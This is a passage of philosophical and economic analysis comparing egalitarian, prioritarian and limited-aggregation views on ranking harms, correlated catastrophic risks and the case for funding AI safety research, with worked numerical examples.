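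Equality between groups can change even when the distribution of welfare among individuals does not. Suppose the million comfortable people belong to two ethnic groups of equal size, and a faulty medical system lowers the welfare of 10,000 of them from 50 to 20. If the victims come equally from both groups, the groups' average welfare stays equal. If they all come from one group, its average falls by 0.6 and the other's stays the same. Individual welfare levels are identical in the two cases, so no measure of inequality between individuals can distinguish them. The American hospital software that favored white patients over sicker Black patients caused the second kind of harm.

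An analyst who cares about groups therefore needs an additional measure and has to decide which groups matter. Two groups can have the same average even though some members of each are destitute, and equal averages would not stop one group from dominating another.

### Levelling down and extinction

Harm C takes 0.045 units from each of the million and nothing from the claimants, which narrows the gap between the two groups from 30 to 29.955. If inequality is bad in itself, Harm C is good in one respect, even though nobody gains from it. Many people find this absurd, and philosophers call their complaint the levelling-down objection. Harm B is the extreme case, because everyone falls to zero in the catastrophe. No one is then worse off than anyone else, so a person who cared only about equality would have to welcome the catastrophe.

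Egalitarians reply that they care about welfare as well as equality. One way to combine the two is to start with average welfare and subtract a penalty for inequality. Tarsney and Thomas (2022), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, discuss a penalty based on the average gap between people. In a population of fixed size, it amounts to ranking outcomes by

$$V=\bar{w}-\alpha D,$$

where $\bar{w}$ is average welfare, $D$ is the average gap between two people picked at random, and $\alpha$ sets how much inequality matters. If the best-off person in a population of $n$ gains one unit, the average rises by $1/n$ and the average gap rises by nearly $2/n$. So as long as $\alpha$ is below one half, a gain to one person always makes the outcome better overall, and a loss that helps nobody always makes it worse.

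The hypothetical society has an average welfare of 49.88 and an average gap of only 0.24, because nearly everyone has the same welfare. Ending all inequality would therefore add at most 0.12 to $V$, while extinction would subtract 49.88. With $\alpha$ at 0.25, preventing A is worth 0.060, preventing B 0.050 and preventing C 0.045. Harm A ranks first because it widens the gap between claimants and everyone else to 40, and it ranks above B whenever $\alpha$ is above about 0.13.

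This reply concedes that extinction has one tiny advantage. Someone who can't accept even that could adopt a different view that Tarsney and Thomas describe. It ranks people from worst off to best off and gives each person's welfare a positive weight, which is smaller the higher the person ranks. On this view, taking a unit of welfare from a better-off person is less bad than taking it from a worse-off person, but it is not good in any respect.

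A simpler answer is that extinction probably would not make people equal. The example puts everyone who dies at zero, but the relevant measure may be how well a whole life goes. A five-year-old who dies in a catastrophe has had far less than an 80-year-old who dies beside her, and both may have had less than ancestors who lived out their lives in peace. If equality is measured over whole lives, a sudden extinction would leave a great deal of inequality and create some new inequality.

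### The equally-distributed equivalent

Fleurbaey builds concern for equality into a single number for each outcome. The equally-distributed equivalent is the welfare level which, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution. To calculate it with the square-root formula from the prioritarian ranking, one averages the square roots of everyone's welfare and then squares the result:

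$$E=\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sqrt{w_i}\Big)^2.$$

If one person has 64 units and another has 16, the average of the square roots is 6, and squaring it gives an equivalent of 36. Their average is 40, so the loss from inequality is 4 units per person. In the hypothetical society, the equivalent is 49.854, slightly below the average of 49.880.

When the future is uncertain, Fleurbaey calculates the equivalent for each possible outcome and averages the results, weighted by probability. The next table shows how much each harm lowers that average, alongside the ex post prioritarian scores for the same formula.

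| Harm | Equivalent if it happens | Probability | Expected fall in the equivalent | Ex post prioritarian score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49.780 | 1 | 0.074 | 5,239 |
| B | 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.050 | 7,089 |
| C | 49.809 | 1 | 0.045 | 3,183 |

The egalitarian ranks A first and the ex post prioritarian ranks B first, although both use square roots and look at final outcomes. They always agree about outcomes that are certain, which is why both rank A above C. They disagree about risk because the egalitarian squares the average square root before weighting it by probability. Squaring roughly doubles the percentage loss from harm A, from 0.074% to 0.148%, but leaves the loss from the catastrophe at 100%. A small certain loss therefore counts for about twice as much relative to losing everything.

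Fleurbaey derives his measure from two main principles. The first is that an option that will turn out at least as well as another whatever happens is at least as good before the outcome is known. The second covers risks that will leave everyone equally well off whatever happens. The population is then like one person taking a gamble, so a policymaker should go by people's own expected welfare.

The measure follows from the two principles. The first principle lets us replace the distribution in each possible outcome with its equivalent, given to everyone, without making the option better or worse. Everyone is then equal in every outcome, so by the second principle we average the equivalents across outcomes.

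Each kind of prioritarian breaks one of these principles. Ex ante prioritarians can prefer a coin toss that is sure to turn out worse. Ex post prioritarians would make each of the million people give up 0.08 units for protection against a risk with an expected loss of only 0.05 units per person. Someone using the expected equivalent would make each person give up no more than about 0.05 units.

For these three harms, the egalitarian ranking matches the ex ante prioritarian one, and B overtakes A at the same probability, about 1 in 680. They match because the catastrophe takes the same proportion of welfare from everyone. The rankings differ if each person instead has a separate 1-in-1,000 chance of falling to zero. About a thousand people would then fall to zero while the rest were unaffected. The egalitarian's expected equivalent would fall by 0.100, twice as much as under the original B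 and more than under A, whereas an ex ante prioritarian would give both versions of B the same score.

The first launch carries a 3% chance that everyone gets 1,400 years of life, which is worth 42 years each if years of life measure welfare. The second holds a lottery that gives 1,400 years to 3% of people and kills the rest, which the square-root formula values at only 1.26 years each. By this measure, the first launch is slightly better than leaving everyone with 40 years, and the second is far worse.

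Like the prioritarian formula, this one has a weakness at zero. If $\gamma$, which sets how much the worst off matter, is 1 or more, the equivalent is zero whenever even one person has zero welfare. If death counts as zero welfare, one person's death would then be as bad as everyone's. An egalitarian can avoid this by choosing a $\gamma$ below 1 or giving death a welfare above zero, but either choice affects the ranking.

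### Why equal risks make disasters likelier

The expected equivalent measures equality of outcomes. Policymakers also care about equality of risk, but Ralph Keeney's 1980 theorem shows that this goal conflicts with avoiding disasters.

Suppose one worker at a plant has a 0.2 chance of dying and another has no risk. A new rota gives each of them a 0.1 chance. The expected number of deaths is still 0.2, but if their risks are independent, there is now a 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 chance that both die, which could not happen under the old rota.

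The same thing happens with any two independent risks. Let the risks be $m+d$ and $m-d$, so that the expected number of deaths is $2m$ whatever $d$ is. The chance that both people die is

$$(m+d)(m-d)=m^2-d^2,$$

which is largest when $d$ is zero and the risks are equal. Making the risks more equal therefore always makes a double death more likely. It also makes it more likely that nobody dies, because otherwise the expected number of deaths would rise. At the plant, the chance of no deaths goes up from 0.80 to 0.81, and the chance of exactly one falls from 0.20 to 0.18.

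Bernard and colleagues call one distribution of deaths more catastrophic than another if it has the same average but is more spread out in this way. The theorem extends to any number of people with independent risks, since the deaths of people outside the transfer add to the total in each case. A rule that caps each person's risk can thus lead to larger accidents if it redistributes risk without reducing the total.

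### When everyone's risk is connected

Bernard and colleagues extend the theorem to correlated risks, which are the usual kind in catastrophes. If two people have risks $p_1$ and $p_2$, the chance that both die is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

where $\rho$ (rho) is the correlation between their deaths. It is zero for independent risks, positive if the two tend to die together, and negative if the death of one makes the death of the other less likely.

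A policy that makes risks more equal may now also change the correlation. If the correlation stays the same or rises, Keeney's conflict remains. If it falls far enough, the policy can make risks more equal and disasters less likely. In one of their examples, two people start with independent risks of 1/2 and 1/4, so the chance that both die is 1/8. A transfer then gives each a risk of 3/8. If they always die together, the chance of a double death triples to 3/8, but if they never do, it drops to zero. A correlation of −1/15 keeps the chance at 1/8, so in this example the correlation only has to be slightly negative for the transfer to make a double death less likely.

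With more than two people, we can't tell from the correlations between pairs alone whether a change makes large disasters more likely. If the transfer doesn't change how the two people's risks are connected to everyone else's, the rule for two people still applies, and Keeney's conflict remains unless the correlation between those two risks falls far enough. If the transfer does change those connections, large disasters can become either more or less likely.

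New technology can easily change both how equally risk is shared and how equal the outcomes are. Bernard and colleagues give the example of a better navigation system for cars, which would narrow the difference in risk between good and bad drivers. But a software bug could also make every car crash on the same day. Widespread use of a single AI system could have the same two effects.

Harm B is the limiting case, because everyone has the same 1-in-1,000 chance of losing everything and nobody could make the risk more equal. Another of their results implies that, for those individual risks, no arrangement is more catastrophic than one in which everyone dies or no one does. Making people's deaths less correlated can therefore make B less catastrophic while keeping everyone's risk equal. For example, ten regions might run separate AI systems that fail independently. The next table compares four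 arrangements, assuming that each region has the same mix of rich and poor. In all four, each person has a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying and the expected number of deaths is 1,004.

| How the risk strikes | Chance that anyone dies | Deaths if it strikes | Expected fall in the equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone or no one | 1 in 1,000 | 1,004,000 | 0.050 |
| Ten regions independently | About 1 in 100 | Usually 100,400 | 0.095 |
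| Each person independently | Practically certain | About 1,004 | 0.100 |
| A lottery with a fixed number of losers | Certain | 1,004 | 0.100 |

Someone averse to catastrophes ranks the top row worst and the bottom row best. An egalitarian using Fleurbaey's measure reverses this order, because the lottery in the bottom row always leaves some people worse off than others, while everyone shares the same outcome in the top row whether or not the catastrophe happens.

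Fleurbaey accepts this consequence. He finds it intuitive that a hazard sure to kill somebody is worse than one that may well spare everyone. He calls the opposing wish to avoid catastrophes an illusion that appeals to us only because we imagine a disaster in one generation would endanger the next. That cannot happen in his model, because the population is fixed and already includes any future people who matter.

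That answer is reasonable for a disaster that kills many people but leaves a surviving society. It does not settle the case of human extinction, where the size of the future population is at stake. A person could consistently prefer shared risks within a generation and still want ten separate AI systems instead of one, so that somebody would be left to rebuild. The egalitarian measure can represent that preference only after we decide how to count people who would never be born.

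### Whether people are averse to catastrophes

*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) reviews surveys that asked people to choose between risks to other people's lives. Of the 19 results it lists, 13 indicate acceptance of catastrophes, meaning that people chose the more spread-out distribution of deaths. Three indicate aversion and three are mixed. Policymakers, by contrast, sometimes assume that the public wants extra protection against large disasters.

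In one of these studies, Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people about safety on the London Underground. Only 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, and 67% thought the separate accidents were worse.

Some results reflect people's attitudes to fairness more than their attitudes to disasters. Keller and Sarin described 100 islanders threatened by a fatal disease and a limited supply of serum. Equal doses would leave each islander with a 10% chance of dying. Giving all the serum to the 50 northerners would leave them with a 5% chance and the 50 southerners with 15%. Ten people die on average either way, and 52 of the 53 participants chose equal doses. By Keeney's theorem, equal doses make the death toll more variable, so this choice counts as accepting catastrophe. But the difference is tiny, with a standard deviation of 3.00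 deaths against 2.96, and participants' choices almost perfectly matched their views about which option was fairer. They presumably wanted to treat the islanders equally and did not think about the variability.

The wording of a question can also reverse the answer. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. Under one program, 400 of them will die. Under the other, there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that everyone does. When the question gave the outcomes as deaths, 78% of people chose the gamble. When it gave the same outcomes as lives saved, 72% chose the certain option. Druckman later used a version that stated both deaths and lives saved, and 43% chose the certain option.

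The studies that found aversion were each unusual. One surveyed 22 senior French officials, who were responsible for local safety. Another asked about nuclear accidents, which people particularly dread. In the third, 100 of 118 people would sacrifice one anonymous person to save the other 99 rather than expose all 100 to a 1-in-100 risk. But when Keller and Sarin repeated the question, 42 of 53 preferred to share the risk.

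Experiments with real money give conflicting results. Friedl and colleagues found that people would pay more to insure against a loss that might strike them alone than against one that would strike others too, as an egalitarian would expect. But Rohde and Rohde found that when people stood to gain, they preferred their chances to be independent of other people's. In games where one player chose a gamble for two, researchers found no clear evidence that people preferred gambles in which both players would win or lose together to gambles in which one would win and the other would lose.

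The economist Thomas Schelling gave a practical reason for preferring a common fate. If a family of four must fly, and one of four planes is defective but no one knows which, they do best to take the same plane. Each person's chance of surviving is the same as if they flew separately, and hardly anyone risks being bereaved.

Rheinberger and Treich conclude that most participants, who were mainly Americans and Europeans, did not want regulators to give extra weight to catastrophes. This is some evidence against adding such a weight to AI risks on the public's behalf. But the choices were hypothetical, and most involved fewer than a thousand deaths. People may also fail to grasp large numbers. Several researchers have found that each additional death affects people less as the total rises, which could make a million deaths seem not much worse than a hundred thousand, a judgment few people would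 defend on reflection. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that losing 200 million Americans at once would be far more than a million times as bad as losing 200, because it would destroy most of the country. Surveys about train crashes cannot test that claim.

### When the dead affect the ranking

Utilitarians and prioritarians can ignore anyone whom a decision does not affect, but egalitarians usually can't, because changing one person's welfare also changes how it compares with everyone else's. Fleurbaey considers this the most serious challenge to his measure, and he proves that it applies to any view on which inequality is bad and his first principle holds.

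A version of his example shows why. Ann and Bob each have a welfare of 20. Ann could take a coin toss that would leave her with either 40.1 or 0.1, raising her expected welfare to 20.1. Bob is unaffected, so the toss seems to be an improvement. In another toss, both would end up with 29.9 or both with 9.9. Each would then expect 19.9, so this toss seems worse than no toss, and therefore worse than Ann's. If the coin lands heads, the joint toss gives both people 29.9, while Ann's gives her 40.1 and Bob 20. If it lands tails, the joint toss gives both 9.9, while Ann's leaves her with 0.1 and Bob with 20. An egalitarian who uses the square-root formula prefers the joint toss either way, which contradicts the earlier ranking. With a milder dislike of inequality, the same contradiction arises with smaller margins.

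Fleurbaey's measure counts the dead, so the welfare of medieval peasants can influence how much risk we take today, even though our decisions cannot affect them. This seems strange, but Fleurbaey replies that it is less strange than it sounds, because the measure discourages gambles that could leave our descendants worse off than our ancestors, which resembles familiar ideas about sustainability. He also expects that counting the dead will seldom make much difference in practice.

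In the hypothetical society, including past people in the equivalent can reverse the ranking. If they were as well off as the living, Harm B overtakes Harm A once there are about 920,000 of them, slightly fewer than the society's present population. The catastrophe no longer leaves everyone equal, because the living have nothing while the dead have had decent lives. In the real world, past humans outnumber living ones by more than ten to one.

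Tarsney and Thomas prove more generally that many non-additive views come to rank options as an additive view would as the background population grows. A view is additive if the value of a world is the sum of what each life contributes separately, as it is for utilitarians and prioritarians. The background population is everyone whose number and welfare do not depend on the decision. Average utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by average welfare, comes to rank them by the sum of the differences between each life's welfare and the background average. Several egalitarian views, including one that uses the equally-distributed equivalent, approach prioritarianism.

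The algebra is short for the square-root formula. Let the background contain $Z$ people whose average square root is $r$. If a decision adds $n$ people whose square roots sum to $S$, the average over everyone becomes

$$\frac{Zr+S}{Z+n}=r+\frac{S-nr}{Z+n}.$$

When $Z$ is very large, the last term is tiny and its denominator is almost the same for every option. Squaring the expression multiplies that term's effect by about $2r$, which is also the same for every option. So the options rank by $S-nr$, the sum of $\sqrt{w_i}-r$ over the people affected. This is a prioritarian sum in which a new life counts as a gain only if it is better than the background's equivalent.

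This matters for AI because an additive view makes the value of survival grow in proportion to the number of future people. Someone who adopts a non-additive view to escape the enormous totals in Greaves and MacAskill's calculation may therefore still face them. Tarsney and Thomas illustrate this for average utilitarianism by asking how large a reduction in extinction risk would justify lowering the average welfare of the ten billion people now alive from 1.5 to 1. In their example, the chance of extinction starts at one half, 10¹⁷ future people will have an average welfare of 2 if humanity survives, and the background population has an average welfare of zero.

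| Background population | Reduction needed |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 4 |
| 10¹³ | About 1 in 8,000 |
| 10²⁰ | About 1 in 40 million |

With no background, the number of future people hardly matters, because they raise the average to about 2 whether there are a trillion of them or a million trillion. With a background of 10²⁰ people near zero, future people raise the average in proportion to their number.

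The argument needs a large background population, and the roughly 100 billion humans who have ever lived are too few. Counting wild mammals since the extinction of the dinosaurs gives about 6.6 × 10¹⁷. Weighting each animal by its lifespan and number of cortical neurons, and treating all mammals as mice, reduces this to about 2 × 10¹³. That is still over a thousand times the present human population, which is enough to make survival far more important on this view. But the importance of survival grows in full proportion to the future population only if the background population is also much larger than the future population. Tarsney and Thomas reach that size only by supposing that many advanced civilizations exist elsewhere in the universe, which they admit is speculative.

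An egalitarian could count only the future that our actions can affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply that people who do this can work against each other even when they have the same values and information. In their example, two average utilitarians make choices, one after the other. The first creates a person with a welfare of −1 who will live later, instead of a person with a welfare of zero who will live now. The miserable person will still count when the second utilitarian chooses, and counting that person will lead the second to choose better. Both would have preferred a result without the miserable person. This is a real drawback, though some may find it easier to accept than making the amount we spend on preventing extinction depend on prehistoric mice.

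The kind of egalitarianism also matters. One view gives each person's welfare a weight that falls by a constant proportion at each step from the worst off to the best off. As the background population grows, this view approaches one that gives absolute priority to the worse off, rather than ordinary prioritarianism. It can imply that adding one excellent life makes the world so much worse that no number of even better lives could make up for it. Tarsney and Thomas treat this as a reason to reject the view.

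Even where the result applies, new lives count in favor of survival only if they are better than the background's level, so survival is not guaranteed to be good. If the background consists mostly of small animals with short lives, that level is probably near or below zero, and ordinary human lives would easily exceed it. But if the background consists mostly of flourishing civilizations on other planets, a future of merely decent human lives would count against survival, and more such people would make it worse.

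## Limits on adding up small claims against large ones

The standard utilitarian, prioritarian and egalitarian rankings all let enough small losses outweigh a large one. For example, a prioritarian who uses the square-root formula ranks Harm A above Harm C, but would rank Harm C first if its nuisance affected about 1.65 million people instead of a million. Some philosophers think no number of trivial losses should take priority over saving a person's life. Their view could also undermine a common argument for working on AI catastrophes, because that argument adds up very small reductions in risk across a great many people.

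### The late train

Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, imagines a driverless train that will kill an unconscious man on the track unless a bystander pulls a lever to stop it. Stopping the train will make all the passengers late. Curran thinks the bystander must pull the lever no matter how many passengers there are. But if each delay is a small harm, then with enough passengers the delays add up to more harm than the man's death.

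One could defend saving the man by denying that any amount of lateness can be worse than a death. Curran instead allows that a vast number of late arrivals might be worse, but holds that the bystander still has a duty to save him. On her view, people sometimes ought to choose the option that does less good.

One reason not to add up the delays is that each passenger loses only a few minutes and nobody suffers the total. Philosophers call this the separateness of persons, and Curran traces it to John Rawls and Robert Nozick. She also draws on Frances Kamm's argument about respect, that weighing minor inconveniences against a man's life fails to take seriously what he stands to lose.

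Taken alone, the first reason would also count against saving two strangers rather than one, since nobody experiences the sum of two deaths. Yet almost everyone would save the two. Philosophers who refuse to add up claims can explain this choice by balancing one death against another, which leaves the remaining person's claim unopposed. By the same reasoning, an official should repair the larger of two benefits offices when every claimant would lose the same amount, so the dispute is about cases where the losses are unequal.

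### Which claims count

A claim is one person's reason to object to an option, and it is stronger the more that person stands to lose. Claims compete when no option satisfies them all. Pairwise comparison means comparing each claim with each competing claim, one pair at a time, and satisfying the strongest. The number of people on each side matters, if at all, only when the strongest claims are equally strong.

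Few people would use pairwise comparison in every case. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, asks what a public health manager should do with a budget that could either save one young adult from fatal appendicitis or prevent some number of cases of paraplegia. Pairwise comparison favors saving the life, however many cases of paraplegia could be prevented. Voorhoeve thinks that enough cases of paraplegia should take priority over the life, but that no number of mild headaches should. In an online survey he reports of 532 people, 64% agreed with him on both points, 31% would always save the life, and 4% thought that enough headaches could outweigh it too. The respondents were mostly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, so the survey is weak evidence of what the general public thinks.

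Voorhoeve defends limited aggregation, the view that one may add up claims only when they are relevant, meaning that each is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. On this view, a manager first measures each claim by how much the person would gain from help, giving more weight to people who are worse off. The manager then discards the irrelevant claims and chooses the option that satisfies the remaining claims with the greatest total strength.

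To decide which claims are relevant, Voorhoeve asks how far people may favor themselves. Suppose a man can use his money either to prevent his own paraplegia or to cure a stranger's fatal illness. Curing the stranger would be admirable, but he is morally free to save himself, so a claim against paraplegia is relevant to a claim against death. If he faced only a headache, the stranger should come first even from his own point of view, so Voorhoeve thinks the manager can leave headaches out.

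In Harm C, each victim loses less than a thousandth of their welfare. Hardly anyone would say that a person may refuse to give up that much to save someone else from losing half of theirs. The claims of C's victims are then irrelevant, so A ranks above C whether C affects a million people or a billion.

Critics object that limited aggregation makes a choice between two options depend on a third that nobody will take. Suppose a health service can prevent either a thousand cases of paraplegia or a billion severed fingers, and that a lost finger is relevant to paraplegia but not to death. Under limited aggregation, the service should save the fingers if those are the only options. If it could instead save one person from dying, the finger claims become irrelevant, and it should prevent the paraplegia. The service would therefore have to find out whether the dying patient is treatable, even though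 it will not treat the patient either way.

Voorhoeve replies that promises work in a similar way. Someone who prefers to live alone may decline to give a spare room to an asylum seeker. If an old friend then asks for the room, which the owner promised them years ago, the owner may no longer choose to live alone. But the owner may take in the asylum seeker instead, because that does enough good to excuse breaking the promise. The friend's request changes what the owner may do even though the friend never gets the room. The comparison shows that this pattern of choice can be reasonable, but it is less help to an agency that wants a fixed ranking of AI risks, since adding one risk could reverse the order of two others.

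The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that every public health system spends money on minor ailments, and few people complain. Voorhoeve answers that some colds turn into dangerous lung infections, and that citizens may pay more into a system that also treats minor problems, in which case those treatments take nothing from urgent ones. When minor and urgent treatments did compete directly, the public seemed to agree with Voorhoeve. In 1990, there was an outcry when Oregon officials recommended, on grounds of cost-effectiveness, that a health program for the poor rank capping teeth above treating fatal appendicitis.

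### Ten patients or AI security

Curran applies these ideas to a philanthropist called Arthur. He can pay for a treatment that will almost certainly save ten patients who will otherwise certainly die, or he can fund AI security research. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal AI catastrophe within their lifetimes, and his donation would halve that risk. The research saves 50 lives in expectation (100,000,000 × 0.0000005), so it comes out ahead by five to one in a ranking by expected deaths.

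Ex ante, before the outcomes are known, each of the ten patients has a claim to almost the whole value of a life. Each of the 100 million people has a claim to a reduction of 1 in 2 million in their risk of death. A patient's claim is about two million times as strong, so if claims are compared pairwise, one person's against another's, Arthur must treat the ten patients.

Limited aggregation would favor the research only if the tiny claims were relevant. To test this, Curran imagines Harry, who sees a child choking on the far side of a dangerous road. If he crosses to help, there is a very small risk that a car will kill him. Most people think he must cross, so a tiny risk to one's own life is not relevant to someone else's probable death. The claims of the 100 million therefore do not count, and Arthur must again treat the patients. Curran accepts that people may react differently if the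 rescuer must enter a lottery with a small chance of death, but she trusts judgments about everyday risks more.

The case for the research looks more promising ex post, because we then consider the people who will actually die. If each person's risk were independent, about 100 people would die without Arthur's donation and about 50 with it. He could tell the ten patients that he was letting them die to save about 50 others.

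But this catastrophe would kill either everyone in the country or no one, so there is no possible outcome in which 50 people die because Arthur treated the patients. Curran discounts the claim of each of the 100 million potential victims by 99.99995%, the chance that the donation makes no difference. Each claim is then as weak ex post as it was ex ante. Arthur can be practically certain that nobody will die as a result of his choosing the patients, so he cannot justify abandoning them by pointing to other deaths.

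The correlated and independent versions have the same expected number of deaths. Curran replies that an expected number matters only to the extent that it reflects what we can reasonably expect to happen. Her ex post argument, like Fleurbaey's egalitarian measure, implies that a correlated risk is less urgent than independent ones.

### The three harms again

The next table gives the strongest claim that any one person has to have each harm prevented. Claims about risks count for less when the harm is less likely.

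| Harm | Strongest claim, ex ante | Strongest claim, ex post |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B, striking everyone or no one | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B, striking each person separately | 0.05 | About 50 |
| C | 0.045 | 0.045 |

Pairwise comparison ranks A first because each claimant in A has 200 times as much at stake as anyone in B. An official who used this method and had enough money to prevent two harms would choose A and B, whereas a utilitarian would leave the claimants in A unprotected. If B struck people separately, an ex post comparison would rank B above A because of the claims of the people B ruined.

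Under limited aggregation, A's lead over B is less secure than the patients' lead in Arthur's case. Harm B exposes each person to a 1-in-1,000 risk of death, about the risk of cycling 35,000 miles by the figure Greaves and MacAskill cite. Many people would say that nobody has to run that risk to save a stranger from losing half their welfare. If they are right, B's claims are relevant and its larger total puts it first. Someone who measures sacrifices strictly by expected welfare would disagree and keep A first, because the risk lowers each person's expected welfare by only 0.05 units, hardly more than the nuisance in C.

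### From 10% to 9%

Some researchers think the risk from AI is far higher than the one in a million that Arthur's country faces. Hubinger estimated it at more than 10% over the next decade, and the British magazine Prospect reports that Geoffrey Hinton called this figure "not unreasonable" on television in September 2026. The same article criticizes journalists for accepting such claims on the authority of people in the industry.

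Suppose the risk is 10% and a policy would cut it to 9%. Each person's risk of death would fall by 1 in 100 rather than 1 in two million, so each claim is 20,000 times as strong as in Curran's case. In a country of 100 million, the policy would save a million lives in expectation. Pairwise comparison would still require Arthur to treat the ten patients, or even a single patient, because someone who will otherwise certainly die has a stronger claim than someone whose risk of death would fall by 1 in 100. Many people will find this harder to believe than anything in the case for ranking risks by total expected harm.

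Limited aggregation probably gives a different answer. If Harry had a 1-in-100 chance of dying on the road, most people would call crossing heroic and would not blame him for not crossing. The 100 million claims would then be relevant, and their total would favor the policy over the patients by 100,000 to one.

Curran anticipates the objection that real catastrophic risks may start much higher than in her example. She replies that the claims are weak mainly because we can change these risks so little, whatever their starting level. Nobody, she argues, can predictably control the very far future. However, she allows that leaving money in trust might help future people with high probability, and that prioritarian weighting might strengthen future people's claims if a high risk means they can expect to be badly off.

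This answer is good for people who will live thousands of years from now, but weaker for a catastrophe that might happen within a decade and kill people already alive. How far anyone can reduce that risk is an empirical question and depends on the size of the effort. The next table compares Arthur's donation with estimates from Greaves and MacAskill and from Shulman and Thornley, whose package also covers pandemics and nuclear war.

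| Effort | Cut in each person's risk | Strength of each claim, compared with Arthur's case |
|---|---|---|
| $100 for AI safety (Greaves and MacAskill) | 1 in a trillion | 1/500,000 |
| Arthur's donation | 1 in two million | 1 |
| $1 billion for AI safety (Greaves and MacAskill) | 1 in 100,000 | 20 |
| $400 billion package (Shulman and Thornley) | About 1 in 1,800 | About 1,100 |
| Policy that cuts the risk from 10% to 9% | 1 in 100 | 20,000 |

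Neither Voorhoeve nor Curran says how much a policy must reduce each person's risk of death before their claims become relevant to a certain death. Wherever the threshold is, crossing it makes an abrupt difference. If it is 1 in 1,000, saving ten patients takes priority over a policy that reduces the risk for 100 million people by slightly less than that, although the policy would save nearly 100,000 of them in expectation. If the reduction is slightly above the threshold, the policy takes priority because it would save about ten thousand times as many people in expectation.

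### One donation or a whole program

Whether a claim is relevant can also depend on whether we assess a single donation or many donors' combined donations. Suppose the risk is 10%, and 20,000 donors can each lower it by as much as Arthur can. If we assess them one at a time, each must treat ten patients, and together they save 200,000 people. If we assess them as a group, and 1-in-100 claims are relevant, they should all fund the research, which saves a million people in expectation.

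In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), Curran illustrates this problem with a volcano that has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing all ten million people in a city. An engineering project would remove the danger and save 5,000 lives in expectation, but the same money could cure one man, Donald, of a fatal illness. Her argument about Arthur seems to require curing Donald rather than funding the project. She agrees that this is hard to accept, because governments plainly ought to prepare for natural disasters.

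One solution is to assess whole programs. Protecting one city will probably save no one, but a government that protects many places from many hazards can be almost certain of saving lives somewhere, so the program has strong ex post claims in its favor. Curran doubts that this would help with catastrophic risks, because each project reduces the risk so slightly that a program would need an impractical number of them.

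Adding up claims is also limited when every project addresses the same catastrophe, because together the projects cannot reduce the risk by more than its starting level. Two donations like Arthur's would eliminate his country's risk but would still almost certainly save nobody. If the risk starts at 10%, even a perfect program gives each person only a claim to a 1-in-10 chance of being saved. That claim may well be relevant when the alternative is saving someone who would otherwise certainly die, but it cannot win a pairwise comparison with that person's claim.

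Curran acknowledges that pairwise comparison is too demanding even for natural disasters. Under it, the certain rescue of one person would take priority over a program with a 70% chance of saving many lives. She suggests that limited aggregation could avoid this result. Supporters of AI policy can also appeal to limited aggregation, as long as the less probable benefits of that policy still count as relevant.

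Assessing whole programs also makes it too easy to justify their parts. Someone could add a useless project to a good disaster program, and the larger program would still be likely to save lives. Curran calls this piggybacking. A funder could prevent it by asking what each project adds, but then the useful projects would also look too weak to justify, which was the original problem.

Her other solution depends on why a benefit is improbable. Earthquake-resistant buildings reliably save lives when an earthquake comes, and over a long enough period one probably will. Curran thinks attempts to prevent far-off catastrophes are different, because we have little confidence that they would work at all. By this standard, a dependable way to shut down a dangerous AI system would be more like an earthquake-resistant building than speculative research.

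It seems most reasonable to assess the decision someone actually faces. A legislature should consider the whole effect of a law, and a donor should consider what one donation adds. On this view, however, each of the 20,000 donors would have a duty to treat patients, even though they should all fund the research if they could decide together.

### Prospects, outcomes and the order of discounting

The ex ante version of the view would rule out much of ordinary public health. In another of Curran's cases, 100 million people each have an independent 0.005% risk of a fatal disease. A cheap pill would protect them all and save about 5,000 lives, but the health service can instead give an expensive treatment to one man who already has the disease. Each person's claim to the pill is tiny, so the view implies that the service should treat the one man, although thousands of others will almost certainly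 die.

The ex post version can require a treatment that nobody wants. Suppose exactly one person in a million will die of a disease, and no one can tell who. A pill would prevent the death but make everybody nauseous, and each person would sensibly prefer a one-in-a-million risk of death to the nausea. Ex post, that person's claim against certain death outweighs any number of claims against nausea, so everyone should take the pill. Like ex post prioritarianism, this violates the principle that an option is better if it gives everyone better prospects.

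Voorhoeve discusses only choices with certain results, so anyone who extends limited aggregation to risks must decide whether to discount claims for improbability before or after judging their relevance. Curran discounts first. If Arthur judged relevance first, the deaths of the 100 million would be relevant to the deaths of the ten. He could then discount the claims and add them up, which would favor the research by 50 to 10.

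Curran rejects judging relevance before discounting because of a case in which a flight path crosses a remote island with one inhabitant. The route would save a great many travelers time, at a tiny risk that a plane will fall on the islander. If we judge relevance first, the travelers' convenience is irrelevant to a death, and no airline may use the route. Her objection is convincing, because the same rule would make it wrong to drive to a restaurant. Discounting first also appeals to people who distrust tiny chances of enormous benefits, because it never requires anyone to give up a certain rescue for one.

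Curran does not treat her argument as a refutation of longtermism, since a reader could equally conclude that something is wrong with refusing to add up claims, given the problems this causes in cases of natural disasters. She finds it plausible both that the bystander must stop the train and that Arthur may at least work on catastrophic risks, but she suspects that no moral theory can consistently allow both. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, finds the same conflict and uses it to argue against Greaves and MacAskill's claim that their conclusion holds on a wide range of ethical views.

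Stronger rights for future people would not resolve the conflict. Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, argues that distant future people have some moral status as "expected persons", and so have at least some rights now. But Curran already assumes that future people have the same kind of claims as anyone else. On her account, their claims are weak because we can do so little to reliably help them.

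### Wilkinson's impossibility results

Wilkinson (2023), in *How to neglect the long term*, argues that rejecting longtermism on moral grounds alone means giving up at least one principle that is hard to reject. He proves this for anyone who denies what he calls In-Principle Longtermism, which is roughly the claim that, in some possible choice, a chance of at most 1 in 1,000 of improving the far future is better than a certain benefit to everyone now alive.

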